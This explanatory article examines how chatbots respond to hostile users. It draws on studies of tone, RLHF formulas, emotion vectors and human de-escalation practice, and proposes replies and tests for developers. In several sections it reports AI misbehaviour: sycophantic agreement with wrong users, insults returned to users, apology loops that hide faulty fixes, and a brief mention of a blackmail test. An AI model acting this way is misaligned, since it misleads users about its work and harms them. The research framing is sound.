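Randomly assigning people to chatbots with different manners avoids the hard-task problem, since both groups face the same tasks. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) did this with 312 people in the United States. Each had eight minutes to find an embassy on a map with help from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The chatbot was warm and encouraging for 155 of them, and brief, without pleasantries, for the other 157. Both versions gave the same route, one step at a time.

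People were more satisfied with the friendly version, rating their conversations 101.9 on average on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 95.9 for the direct version. Of those who used the friendly version, 76% found the embassy, compared with 62% for the direct one. However, the friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when someone seemed confused and added remarks about landmarks, so its tone may not explain why more people succeeded. Another 158 people, who followed written directions without a chatbot, did best.

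Derner and colleagues found no significant difference between the two chatbots in how many messages people sent or how long those messages were. They also found no evidence that people's style had moved towards that of the chatbot they used, or that people picked up the friendly version's positive words.

They did find correlations between each chatbot's language and its user's in 15 of 37 types of word, after correcting for the number of tests. These included numbers (0.39), personal pronouns (0.31) and words for negative emotion (0.16). But the correlations don't show who adapted to whom, and GPT-4.1 may have done most of the adapting, as ChatGPT did in Blevins's data. An experiment of this size could also easily miss convergence as slight as Blevins measured in users.

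The result is mildly discouraging for developers who hope that a gentler assistant will make users gentler, but its bearing on hostility is limited. Participants had no particular reason to be angry, because the website never told them whether they had picked the right building. After a third wrong answer, a friendly tone might matter more, or it might irritate people.

### A test that would separate the explanations

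A developer can randomise the apology itself. If the user in the spending example writes that April is still wrong, the model first writes a new script without an apology. Software then randomly adds either one sentence of apology or a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "Here is a new version of the script". Because the model writes the script before the software chooses, easy and hard faults are equally likely to end up in each group.

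It is also necessary to know whether the script works, because the possible explanations predict different results for working and faulty scripts:

| Explanation | Effect of adding an apology to a working script | Effect of adding an apology to a faulty script |
|---|---|---|
| Users dislike apologies in general | More hostility | More hostility |
| Users dislike apologies in place of a fix | No change | More hostility |
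| Hard tasks cause both apologies and anger | No change | No change |
| Apologies calm people | Less hostility | Less hostility |

In a study with consenting volunteers, researchers can also randomise who gets a deliberately faulty script. A company shouldn't do that to its customers, but it can check afterwards which scripts worked.

The software should assign each user to a group once, at the first complaint, and treat every later reply accordingly. Otherwise the two groups will mix, and the test will measure the effect of a single apology instead of an apology loop. The main result should cover the user's next message and several later turns. The developer should also record which users stopped writing and whether they had a working script by then, because an apology could look calming merely by driving angry people away.

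A test needs more users to detect a smaller effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hostility from 1.66% to 3.16%, it needs about 1,600 users in each group. If the true odds ratio is 1.25, hostility rises only to about 2.07%, and the test needs about 17,000 users in each group. Starting the test only after a complaint reduces the number needed, because hostility is more common at that point. With a starting rate of 5%, about 6,000 users in each group would be enough to detect the same odds ratio.

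Refusals are harder to test this way, because a developer can't grant dangerous requests at random. But the developer can keep the refusal and vary its wording, for example by comparing a bare refusal with one that offers a related task the model can do. The developer should then count insults and repeated requests separately.

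## How training changes a model's answer to hostility

Different stages of training can teach a model to return insults or to apologise repeatedly. It learns from text prediction how quarrels between people usually continue. Post-training then makes some of those continuations less likely and others, including apologies, more likely.

### Why a text predictor tends to continue a quarrel

A base model's training text includes forum threads, novels and film scripts, and training raises the probability the model gives to what came next in each. An insult is a clue to the kind of text it appears in, which helps the model predict what follows.

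Suppose, as an invented example, that a conversation is either a quarrel, in which 60% of replies are hostile, or a request for help, in which none are. One conversation in 60 is a quarrel, and insults are ten times as common in quarrels as in requests for help. Each insult then multiplies the odds that the conversation is a quarrel by ten:

| Insults so far | Chance that this is a quarrel | Chance that the next reply is hostile |
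|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1% |
| 1 | 14% | 9% |
| 2 | 63% | 38% |
| 3 | 94% | 57% |

The example shows how hostility can become the most likely continuation without any wish for revenge, although a real model doesn't sort conversations into just two categories.

A model's own earlier replies also affect its next one. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had models take over one speaker's part in existing conversations. On most measures, the models' first lines resembled that speaker's earlier turns more than the other speaker's, as the human speakers' own lines did. An assistant that has been polite for three turns is therefore somewhat more likely to stay polite, and hostility is probably most likely after one of its own replies has been rude.

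A calm reply can also be the most likely continuation, because the training text describes shop assistants and nurses who stay calm when people shout at them.

### What a reward for civility changes

RLHF uses a reward model, a model of people's preferences that gives each reply a score $r$. In the usual version, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the scores:

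$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a civil reply scores 3 points more than an insult, the reward model expects people to prefer it 95% of the time.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference model, which is usually the base model after some training on example conversations. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

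Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a reply, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how much that difference counts against the reward. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the aim as

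$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this view, RLHF reweights what the model learned from text rather than replacing it.

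To apply this to hostility, suppose that all civil replies earn the same reward and all hostile replies earn a reward that is lower by $\Delta r$. The odds of a hostile reply, meaning its probability divided by that of a civil one, become

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{-\Delta r/\beta}$$

The table calls $\Delta r/\beta$ the penalty. All its numbers are illustrative:

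| Point in the conversation | Hostile replies before training | Penalty | Hostile replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil so far | 1% | 5 | 0.007% |
| Late in a quarrel | 50% | 5 | 0.67% |
| Late in a quarrel, weaker penalty | 50% | 3 | 4.7% |

In the first two rows, training divides the odds of a hostile reply by the same number, about 148. One is still about a hundred times as likely late in the quarrel as in the civil conversation. A fixed penalty therefore makes the model less hostile everywhere without making it less sensitive to the user's hostility.

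Even a 0.67% chance of hostility per reply can matter in a long quarrel. Over ten replies, the chance of at least one hostile reply is about 6.5% if the replies are independent. They aren't quite independent, because a hostile reply stays in the conversation history and makes another more likely.

The penalty could weaken late in a quarrel if the people who compared replies saw few long, abusive conversations, because the reward model would have few examples to learn from. Some of them might also enjoy seeing a bully get a sharp answer. Both explanations for how a penalty of 5 might become 3 are guesses.

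The formula describes an ideal result that real training only approximates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training early. Developers also use other kinds of post-training. The formula is therefore poor at forecasting how often a product will insult people, but it helps test arguments about what training can and can't do.

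### Whether imitation and restraint can be reconciled

*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* argues that the "moral dilemma" between imitating people and behaving well can't be resolved. It also argues that the model's memory of the conversation can override its safeguards as a quarrel goes on.

The formula supports part of this argument. No finite penalty reduces a reply's probability to zero if the reference model could have written it, and a hostile history can raise that probability again. But a rare insult doesn't prove that the two aims are irreconcilable. In the worked example, raising the late-quarrel penalty from 5 to about 9.6 would reduce hostile replies to 0.007%, the same rate as in the civil conversation. This is possible because the reward depends on the conversation as well as the reply. The developer would need comparisons from late in real quarrels, and the model would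 have to generalize from them to new quarrels.

A model that imitates people can imitate a patient shop assistant, but the argument also assumes that it will imitate an average person in a car-park dispute. Culpeper and Tantucci's own theory of reciprocity allows for people who decline to return an insult.

Predicting an angry person's next line, as ChatGPT did in the experiment, is a different task from answering a user, so training can reward different replies to each. People comparing replies might reasonably prefer a convincing insult when the model is predicting and a civil reply when it is answering. The practical difficulty is getting the model to still distinguish the two tasks after fifty hostile messages.

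Tantucci and Culpeper make a stronger point when they say that cultures and situations differ in what counts as bad behaviour. If people disagree about whether a reply is rude, the reward model will learn only a small penalty for it. Suppose that 40% of a reference model's replies are open insults, 10% are sarcastic and 50% are civil. With a penalty of 5 for insults and 0.5 for sarcasm, training reduces insults to about 0.5% but raises sarcasm slightly, to 10.8%. Sarcasm rises despite its penalty because insults are penalised much more, so some of their probability moves to sarcasm. This might be why ChatGPT swore less than the people in the disputes but used more implied impoliteness, although the experiment didn't compare ChatGPT with its base model.

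### Comparing base models with assistants

The most direct way to see what post-training does is to give the same conversation to a base model and to the assistant made from it. Blevins and colleagues did this to compare style, using eight sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, for 16 models in total. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The conversations came from everyday dialogues for learners of English, film scripts and radio interviews. Each model read at least five turns, then wrote all of one speaker's remaining lines.

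Nearly all the models matched the previous speaker's function words more closely than a random line from the same collection did. The instruction-tuned versions mostly converged less than the base models, especially in the Gemma family. The exception was names, which instruction-tuned models repeated from the previous turn more than people did. Larger models converged slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

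This fits the idea that post-training makes a model less influenced by the conversation, but the model may also have a fixed style of its own, which would make it match other people less whether or not it has learned any restraint. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model, for example, used conjunctions such as "and" more often than the human speakers did. Base models, in contrast, may seem to match a speaker who uses few quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many") only because they rarely use such words themselves.

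Blevins and colleagues suggest that the convergence comes from text prediction, because models learn from whole documents, which often have a single author and a consistent style. They didn't test this hypothesis. They also didn't score tone, so their results can't show whether instruction tuning makes a model less likely to return an insult. Running the same comparison on the car-park disputes and counting the insults could test that.

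### Where Gemma's distress comes from

Distress built up in Gemma under repeated rejection. In the eight-turn puzzle tests, more than 70% of the larger Gemma model's conversations reached a frustration score of 5 or more, which counted as strong negative emotion. When Soligo and colleagues used ordinary requests from WildChat instead of impossible puzzles, no model scored 5 before the third turn, so a test with a single complaint would have missed the problem.

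The researchers then tested whether the distress came from pretraining or post-training. Base models don't reliably answer as an assistant, so the researchers gave them the opening of a reply to continue. They made these openings by cutting off 20 of Gemma's most distressed replies, either near the start, while the text was still neutral, or where the first emotional words appeared. Another model paraphrased the openings to sound less like Gemma. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute's OLMo each wrote 50 continuations of every opening.

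The three base models were fairly similar. None averaged more than 1.5 on the number puzzles. On text questions, 14% of the OLMo base model's continuations scored 5 or more, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen, so the Gemma base model's continuations were not the most distressed.

Post-training then made Gemma express more distress and Qwen and OLMo express less. From the neutral openings, the instruction-tuned Gemma expressed strong distress in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and 0% for the instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo.

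The rise from 2% to 6% is not strong evidence by itself. The neutral openings came from only ten replies, all of which became distressed later on, and paraphrasing may not have removed all of Gemma's style. The case is stronger because the rate fell in Qwen and OLMo, which continued the same openings. A later round of preference training removed most of Gemma's distress, which shows that post-training can control the distress but not that it caused it.

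Under the reward formula, an increase from 2% to 6% requires a bonus of only about 1.1. A mild preference for contrite replies would be enough, but nobody outside Google can check whether Gemma's training contained one. Soligo and colleagues had no access to the training data or to versions of the model saved during training, so they couldn't identify which step was responsible.

A model's distressed replies to hostility might come from training data that shows no distress. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. They found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours. Machine-learning researchers who read samples predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model predicted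 it in 86% on the same samples. The search selected for data that would surprise people, so it doesn't show how often this happens by accident. But a developer who searches the training data for insults and desperate apologies and finds none still can't rule the data out as the cause.

### How rewarding agreement could lead to apology loops

RLHF can also make a model give in to a hostile user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They define sycophancy more narrowly than this reference does, as agreeing with a user's false belief. The user may state the belief, imply it through tone or build it up over several turns. If $p$ is the chance that the reference model agrees, training changes it by

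$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over replies that agree, $m_0$ is the same average over replies that correct the user, and $Z$ is the average over all replies. The model becomes more sycophantic whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model is equally likely to agree or not. An illustrative bonus of 1 for agreeing would raise a 2% chance of agreeing to about 5%, but a 50% chance to 73%. In the spending example, suppose the script now works but the user still angrily insists that April is wrong. A model that is confident about the date format will probably keep its answer, but one that was guessing may change a correct total.

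The formula averages $e^{r/\beta}$ rather than the score $r$, so a few replies with very high scores can outweigh many with low ones. Suppose every reply that corrects the user scores 1, while 95% of replies that agree score −1 and the other 5% are charming enough to score 6. Replies that agree then average −0.65, compared with 1 for those that correct. With $\beta = 10$, training favours correction, but with $\beta = 1$ the charming replies dominate and training favours agreement. A developer who checks only the average scores could miss the shift towards agreement.

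Shapira and colleagues found that reward models scored agreement above correction on a sizeable share of test prompts, and that this gap predicted which way the model's behaviour moved. There was also a well-known case in a released product in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained of excessive flattery. OpenAI largely blamed training that gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

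An apology loop needs more than this. In the original spending example, the user is right that April is wrong, so agreeing with her isn't sycophantic. The trouble is that the apology comes with another faulty script. One possible explanation is that people who compare replies can see an apology at a glance but would have to run the script to find out whether it works. If they don't run it, the apology may decide which reply wins. The evidence for this chain is uneven:

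| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reward models sometimes prefer agreement to correction | Shown on test prompts |
| Training on such a reward makes a model agree more | Proved for ideal training, and experiments moved in the predicted direction |
| People prefer replies that apologise to an angry user | Inferred |
| An apology can win even when the fix is faulty | Inferred |
| Earlier apologies in the history make later ones more likely | Partly shown, in Gemma's frustration scores |
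| Repeated apologies make users angrier | Only an association so far |

The evidence only partly supports the fifth step because the frustration scale mixes apology with other emotions. A mild apology for repeated failure scores 1 or 2, and a frantic one in capital letters scores 7 or 8. The scores fell when the researchers hid Gemma's earlier replies, but that doesn't show how much of the fall came from fewer apologies.

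A developer can test the two inferred steps without users by having the reward model score four replies to an angry complaint: a working script and a faulty one, each with and without an apology. If adding an apology raises the score more than fixing the script does, training on that reward could plausibly produce apology loops. The test should cover many complaints, because a reward model may penalise an obvious bug but not a wrong date format.

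### How a model represents the user's anger

RLHF may not be the only source of appeasement, because people in ordinary text also apologise to angry people. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for patterns linked to emotions in the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, without naming it. They averaged the model's activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a vector, a pattern of activity that goes with that emotion. Researchers can test whether the pattern affects the text by adding the vector to the model's activity as it writes, which is called steering. The researchers stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

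The researchers also analysed dialogues in which each speaker's emotion was chosen separately. The model used one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, almost unrelated set for the other speaker's. Both sets worked the same way whether the speaker was the user, the assistant or an invented character. A user's anger therefore doesn't have to spread into the reply, because the model represents the other speaker's anger separately from the current speaker's.

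The vector for anger in the other speaker was most similar to the current speaker's vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", though the similarities were only about 0.33 to 0.36, where 1 means identical. When the researchers added this vector to a conversation that contained only "Hi, Claude", the model wrote that it understood the user was upset and apologised for the inconvenience. No one had complained, so the vector must have produced the apology. The same vectors also applied to invented characters, so the researchers think the model mostly learned them from text prediction. If so, RLHF may strengthen an existing habit of apologising.

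Not every pairing was conciliatory. The vector for a nervous other speaker was closest to those for "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated", and a reply in that tone could make a nervous person more nervous. Claude wrote the dialogues used to produce these vectors, so the similarities may partly reflect how it imagines conversations.

The team also gave the model nine messages that attacked it, including one that called it "completely useless". It typically replied calmly, and the ordinary anger vector stayed inactive. But a second vector became active, derived from dialogues in which a speaker had reason to be angry and didn't show it. The researchers think this vector represents the act of not showing anger, rather than hidden anger. When they steered with vectors of this kind, characters tended to deny the emotion. Steering with them made little difference in a separate test of whether the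 model would resort to blackmail. The vectors also responded to strong praise, which the researchers can't explain.

Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors to compare the base model with the finished assistant, just before each began its reply. Post-training had raised "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered "playful", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate". The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (correlation 0.90), though somewhat larger for the charged ones. This seems more like a general shift in temperament than a specific defence against difficult users. Less spite and stubbornness should mean less retaliation. However, the examples they describe in detail involve flattery, loneliness and the prospect of being shut down, so they don't show how the base model would have answered an insult.

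Those examples also show that post-training doesn't have to make a model more ingratiating. When a user called the assistant "basically perfect", the base model said it was flattered, while the post-trained model disagreed and said the praise made it "a bit uncomfortable".

In steering experiments, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting any of them made it harsher. In one case, a user believed that his paintings predicted the future. With more of the "loving" vector, the model told him that he had a gift. With less of the "calm" vector, it swore at him and told him in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. Training differs from steering, so a developer might be able to teach calm without sycophancy. But an assistant that has learned only to be gentle with angry users could give way to them when they are wrong.

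## Choosing de-escalation techniques from human practice

Nurses, police negotiators and complaints staff have to calm angry people without giving way when those people are wrong, so their techniques are a natural place to look for replies that are gentle but not sycophantic. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) chose de-escalating replies as training examples because such replies keep rapport with the user without mirroring hostility or endorsing a harmful premise.

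### What each technique asks of the speaker

Richmond, Berlin and other American specialists in emergency psychiatry wrote the best-known hospital guidelines, *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient* (2012). They describe a loop in which the clinician listens, finds something to agree with or validate, and then says what the patient should do, such as sit down. The clinician may have to repeat this a dozen times before the patient takes the message in, which they estimate takes ten minutes at most. The aim is to help the patient calm himself. When staff subdue a patient by force, they tend to reinforce his belief that violence is necessary to resolve conflicts.

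The guidelines give three ways for a clinician to agree honestly with a patient. If the patient is angry after three failed attempts to draw blood, the clinician can agree with the fact: "Yes, she has stuck you 3 times." If he complains that the police disrespected him, the clinician can agree that everyone deserves respect, without judging what the police did. If he says anyone would be upset by the wait, the clinician can agree that other patients probably would be. If the clinician cannot honestly agree, the clinician agrees to disagree.

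Clinicians also set limits and offer choices. A limit needs a reasonable consequence that clearly follows from the behaviour, and the clinician should state that consequence as a fact, not a threat. Choices give an alternative to someone who sees no option except to fight or flee. The choices have to be real, so staff shouldn't promise a cigarette in a hospital that bans smoking.

Nonviolent communication, which the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg developed for everyday conflicts, has four steps. The speaker describes what happened without judging it, acknowledges the feelings involved, identifies the need behind them, and makes a request that the other person is free to refuse. In the first step, "You never listen" might become "I've asked twice and the total hasn't changed," which gives the other person less reason to get defensive than an accusation does.

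Crisis negotiators, who talk to hostage takers and people threatening suicide, rely on active listening. They paraphrase what the person has said, name the emotion they hear, ask open questions and leave silences. They delay asking for anything because they expect the person to consider a suggestion only after feeling understood.

Motivational interviewing began as a way of counselling people with alcohol problems. The counsellor reflects the client's own reasons for changing, asks permission before giving advice, and stresses that the decision belongs to the client. The counsellor doesn't argue with a reluctant client, because arguing prompts the client to defend the habit.

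Customer service puts more weight on repair. Staff admit the fault, apologise, put it right and tell the customer what will happen next.

A negotiator can also refuse to reciprocate, by ignoring a threat or by pairing a firm answer with a proposal, as Brett, Shapiro and Lytle described. Refusing to reciprocate lowers the returned rudeness $m$ in the earlier formula for quarrels, while repair lowers the grievance $g$.

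### What training has achieved in hospitals and police forces

Most of the evidence concerns whole training courses, not single techniques, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. *Verbal de-escalation techniques for the prevention and management of workplace violence* (Seiyad, Nimako and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies in healthcare. Training commonly improved staff's knowledge and confidence. The studies with larger falls in violence usually combined training with reporting systems, response teams or clearer policies, so the falls can't be attributed to training alone. The studies also draw on a narrow range of earlier work. Of the 31 citations from one of these studies to another, 12 were to the 2012 guidelines, which rest on expert consensus because the group that wrote them found few studies to draw on.

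*Do education and training programs reduce aggressive behavior toward healthcare workers?*, a Cochrane review of evidence up to June 2020, covers nine studies, all with comparison groups, and 1,688 workers in total. In two trials combined, the estimated short-term effect on aggression was −0.33 standard deviations (95% interval from −1.27 to 0.61), so the true effect could be a large fall or a moderate rise. In the one trial that lasted over a year, the risk of aggression was 14% higher with training (interval from 5% lower to 37% higher). Training may make staff more willing to report incidents, which could hide a real improvement.

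Other reviews look more encouraging. *Preventing Violence against Healthcare Workers in Hospital Settings* reports that violence fell after the intervention in ten of twelve studies, by between 23% and 92%. But hospitals may start training after an unusually bad period, in which case some of the fall would have happened anyway.

*Development and evaluation of a de-escalation training intervention* (Price, Papastavrou Brooks and colleagues, 2024) describes a promising project that trained 276 staff on ten English mental health wards. Conflict incidents fell by 55%, and containment, such as restraint and seclusion, fell by 20%. The same doubt applies to these results, because there were no comparison wards, the training was one of eleven changes, and staff completed only 62% of the checklists that recorded incidents. In forensic psychiatry, *Institutional Silence and Informal Coping* cites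 a review of five studies which found that training had no relevant effect on violent incidents, although staff felt safer.

A course based on the same project as the 2012 guidelines did better on a different measure. *Trauma-informed Care Training in Trauma and Emergency Medicine* reports that an emergency department used significantly less restraint after its staff took the course. But staff decide when to restrain someone, so restraint can fall even if patients are as angry as before.

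Police studies have a similar problem, because they often count how much force officers use. *Does de-escalation training work?* (2020) found 64 evaluations across professions and concluded that knowledge of the effects was limited. Later results are mixed:

| Programme | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, Arizona | 109 officers trained, 107 not, with squads assigned at random | Trained officers used more de-escalation and left more people satisfied |
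| Camden, New Jersey | Other large police agencies in the state | 40% fewer uses of force, perhaps inflated by the design |
| New Jersey as a whole | Before and after statewide reforms | No consistent fall in force |
| An English force | Groups of officers trained at different times, in random order | Less force and no added risk to officers |

The Tempe result comes from CNA's *The Design, Delivery, and Evaluation of Police De-escalation Training* (2024), and the Camden result comes from the Council on Criminal Justice. The statewide result is from the National Policing Institute's *Slowing it down*, which notes that most agencies in New Jersey record very few uses of force in a year. The English result is from Tactical Science's *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers*, a summary of a 2025 trial.

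The evidence that the other techniques reduce anger is weaker. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) bases a prompt on nonviolent communication and cites two studies of training in people, one with Korean nursing students and one with health professionals. Both concern the trainees' own empathy, relationships or stress, not the anger of the people they talk to. For crisis negotiation, the nine hostage cases described earlier show only an association. Trials of motivational interviewing mostly measure drinking, smoking and similar habits weeks or months later. Researchers who study service complaints often ask customers how satisfied they feel, sometimes about imagined failures. Brett, Shapiro and Lytle did observe replies turn by turn, but in negotiations rather than in conversations with users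 of a faulty product.

A developer choosing between two replies needs to know how hostile the next few messages will be after each. Few of these studies measured anything similar. The closest measure is the satisfaction of people who dealt with the Tempe officers, which is also one of the better-controlled results.

### What carries over to text

Much of the hospital advice is about the body. A clinician should stay at least two arm's lengths away, stand at an angle, keep both hands visible and avoid staring. Richmond and colleagues also attribute about 90% of emotional information in spoken English to body language, especially tone of voice. That figure comes from a handbook on verbal self-defence and may be far too high. Even so, "I understand you're upset" can look like a template on a screen, without the tone of voice that can make it sound sincere when a nurse says it.

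Some verbal techniques also fail in text. Clinicians repeat themselves because agitated patients may not take in what they hear, but a user can reread a message, and a model that sends the same reassurance a dozen times has created an apology loop. Silence doesn't work either, because a chat assistant normally writes only after the user does. The guidelines suggest telling a pacing patient that the pacing is frightening, but a model has no body for the user to hurt, so it would be pretending if it wrote that an insult had frightened it.

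Naming the problem, agreeing with the facts, offering choices, stating a limit and keeping replies short all work in writing. A model can also often correct the fault in the same message that acknowledges it, whereas a nurse usually can't shorten the wait that made a patient angry. Clinicians calm a patient first because they can't assess or treat him until he can talk to them. Someone who has typed a coherent complaint about April can already use a corrected script, so the model doesn't need to calm him first.

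Standard phrases are a risk for people too. *De-escalating aggression in acute inpatient mental health settings* (Price, Armitage and colleagues, 2024) contrasts what ward staff and patients have told interviewers. Staff tended to recommend specific skills, while patients cared more about authenticity, a less distant manner and some willingness to bend the rules. The paper argues that a fixed set of techniques can encourage staff to treat patients as objects, which patients experience as inauthentic and dehumanising. A language model is especially prone to this because it can repeat "I hear how frustrated you are" within a conversation and across thousands of them.

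### Six replies to the same insult

Take the fourth message in the spending example, in which the user calls the model useless, and suppose the model has now worked out why April is wrong. These invented replies follow each technique fairly strictly:

| Technique | Reply |
|---|---|
| Clinical de-escalation | "You've told me twice that April is wrong, and it still is. I think the script misreads your bank's dates. I can correct it now, or first show you which payments it missed. Which would you prefer?" |
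| Nonviolent communication | "The April total is still wrong after two corrections. Are you frustrated because you need figures you can rely on? Would you be willing to paste a few rows, so I can see how the dates look?" |
| Active listening | "It sounds as if you're fed up. April is still wrong, and I keep changing things that make no difference. Have I got that right?" |
| Motivational interviewing | "You want a total you can trust, and so far I've wasted your time. Where we go next is up to you. Would you like to hear what I think is wrong with the dates?" |
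| Apology with repair | "I'm sorry, I got the dates wrong. Your bank puts the day first, but the script read the month first. I've corrected that line below, and 03/04 now counts as 3 April." |
| Refusing to reciprocate | "The script read the month first, but your bank puts the day first. The version below corrects that, so 03/04 now counts as 3 April." |

The risk of sounding scripted in the next table is a judgement, not a measurement:

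| Technique | What it acknowledges | Repair | Words | Risk of sounding scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical de-escalation | Her two complaints | Offered, but not yet done | 37 | Low |
| Nonviolent communication | The failure and her likely feelings | None yet | 37 | High |
| Active listening | Her likely feelings and the failed attempts | None | 25 | High |
| Motivational interviewing | Her aim and the wasted time | Waits for permission | 35 | Medium |
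| Apology with repair | The fault | Done | 32 | Low once, high if repeated |
| Refusing to reciprocate | The fault, but not her complaint | Done | 25 | Low, but may seem cold |

Four of the replies leave her without a working script, and three of those four end with a question she has little reason to answer. The nonviolent version does the most harm because it asks how the dates look, although she said in her first message that the file came from a British bank. The question is meant to show attention, but it shows that the model missed what she wrote. Even the clinical reply offers her a choice when she almost certainly wants the fix.

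A better reply follows the clinical guidelines in its first sentence and customer service practice in the rest: "You're right, April was still wrong. Your bank puts the day first, and the script read the month first. The version below corrects that." It agrees with her about the total without agreeing that the model is useless. A brief "sorry" would probably do no harm, since the reply also includes the fix.

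Questions are more useful when the model doesn't know the cause. It could write, "Changing the rounding and the variable names didn't help. Which April payment is missing from the total?" This reply admits that the earlier attempts failed and asks for one fact she hasn't supplied. It also avoids promising a fix the model can't yet deliver.

Honest agreement still works if the user is wrong. Suppose the script is now correct but she insists that the April total is wrong. The model can agree in principle that the total should match her bank statement, say that it gets the same figure when it adds the rows again, and ask what figure the bank shows.

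### How people have reacted to chatbots

In 2019, before current assistants existed, Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser had crowd workers rate how appropriate different systems' replies to abuse were. Polite refusals consistently scored well, while ratings of some other strategies varied with the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. The ratings show what people find appropriate, which may differ from what calms an angry user.

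Chin, Molefi and Yi tested reactions more directly in 2020 by assigning 98 people to insult, threaten or swear at three voice assistants. One avoided the abuse, one responded with empathy and one retaliated. People reported less anger and more guilt after talking to the empathetic assistant. But the participants were abusive because the experiment required it, and had no failed task to be angry about. Empathy may work less well when someone is still waiting for a problem to be fixed.

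*Taming Toxic Talk* studied real hostility. Seven Reddit communities let the researchers contact people whose comments moderators had removed and a classifier had rated toxic. In the first wave, the chatbot quoted the person's comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Many people defended themselves or found the chatbot condescending, and one asked whether its actual purpose was to "piss me off".

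For the second wave, the researchers told the chatbot to be casual and friendly, to avoid judging people and to avoid focusing on specific comments. The chatbot opened with a general question about what makes online conversations productive, or about times when the person had behaved in ways they weren't proud of. The share of hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%, and the share with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%.

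The chatbot's manner was only one of several differences between the waves:

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | August to December 2023 | December 2023 to April 2024 |
| Invitation | Mentioned a comment flagged as toxic | Asked about using Reddit in general |
| People invited | 1,995 | 5,398 |
| People who agreed | 396 (20%) | 497 (9%) |
| Assigned to talk to a chatbot | 305 | 248 |

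The model also changed, from GPT-3.5 for early participants to GPT-4 for later ones. The researchers randomly assigned people to different chatbots or a control group within each wave, but not to the waves themselves. Randomisation therefore doesn't protect the comparison between 29% and 11% from other differences between the waves.

Differences in who agreed could explain the whole fall in hostility. Of every 100 people invited in the first wave, about 20 agreed, of whom about 6 (29%) would be hostile. In the second wave, about 9 agreed, of whom 1 would be hostile. If the new invitation had put off 11 of the original 20, including 5 of the 6 hostile ones, hostility would have dropped to 11% without any effect from the chatbot's manner.

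This explanation works less well for reflection, because losing participants can't increase the number of reflective conversations. On the same rough calculation, which ignores the control groups and people who never answered the first question, that number rose from about 2.4 to 3.1 per 100 invitations. But the rise is small, and a bot that asks people about behaviour they aren't proud of will naturally get more reflective answers.

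People with a more toxic posting history were also more likely to have hostile conversations, so comparing participants' earlier comments across the two waves would help show how much the two groups differed. A stronger test would be to send everyone the same invitation and then randomly assign each person one of the two openings.

In the four weeks after the conversations, the researchers found no significant change in how much participants posted, how toxic their comments were or how often moderators removed those comments. In the first wave, about 70% of the control group had another comment removed. Talking to a chatbot reduced this by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 13 points lower to 8 points higher. The lack of a lasting effect matters less for an assistant, which should help the current conversation go well but shouldn't try to reform its users.

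The most useful lesson for an assistant is to avoid making users explain their insults. Asking the user in the spending example why she called the model useless would turn a conversation about dates into one about her behaviour. The evidence is suggestive, because the first wave differed in many ways besides its opening question, but following the advice has no drawback.

### Matching the reply to the user

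The 2012 guidelines distinguish people who are angry because someone has wronged them, people who use threats to get what they want, and people looking for an excuse to explode. These match three kinds of user fairly well:

| User | Signs in the conversation | What to use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | A failed task, repeated corrections | Honest agreement and repair | "You're right, April was still wrong. This version reads the day first." |
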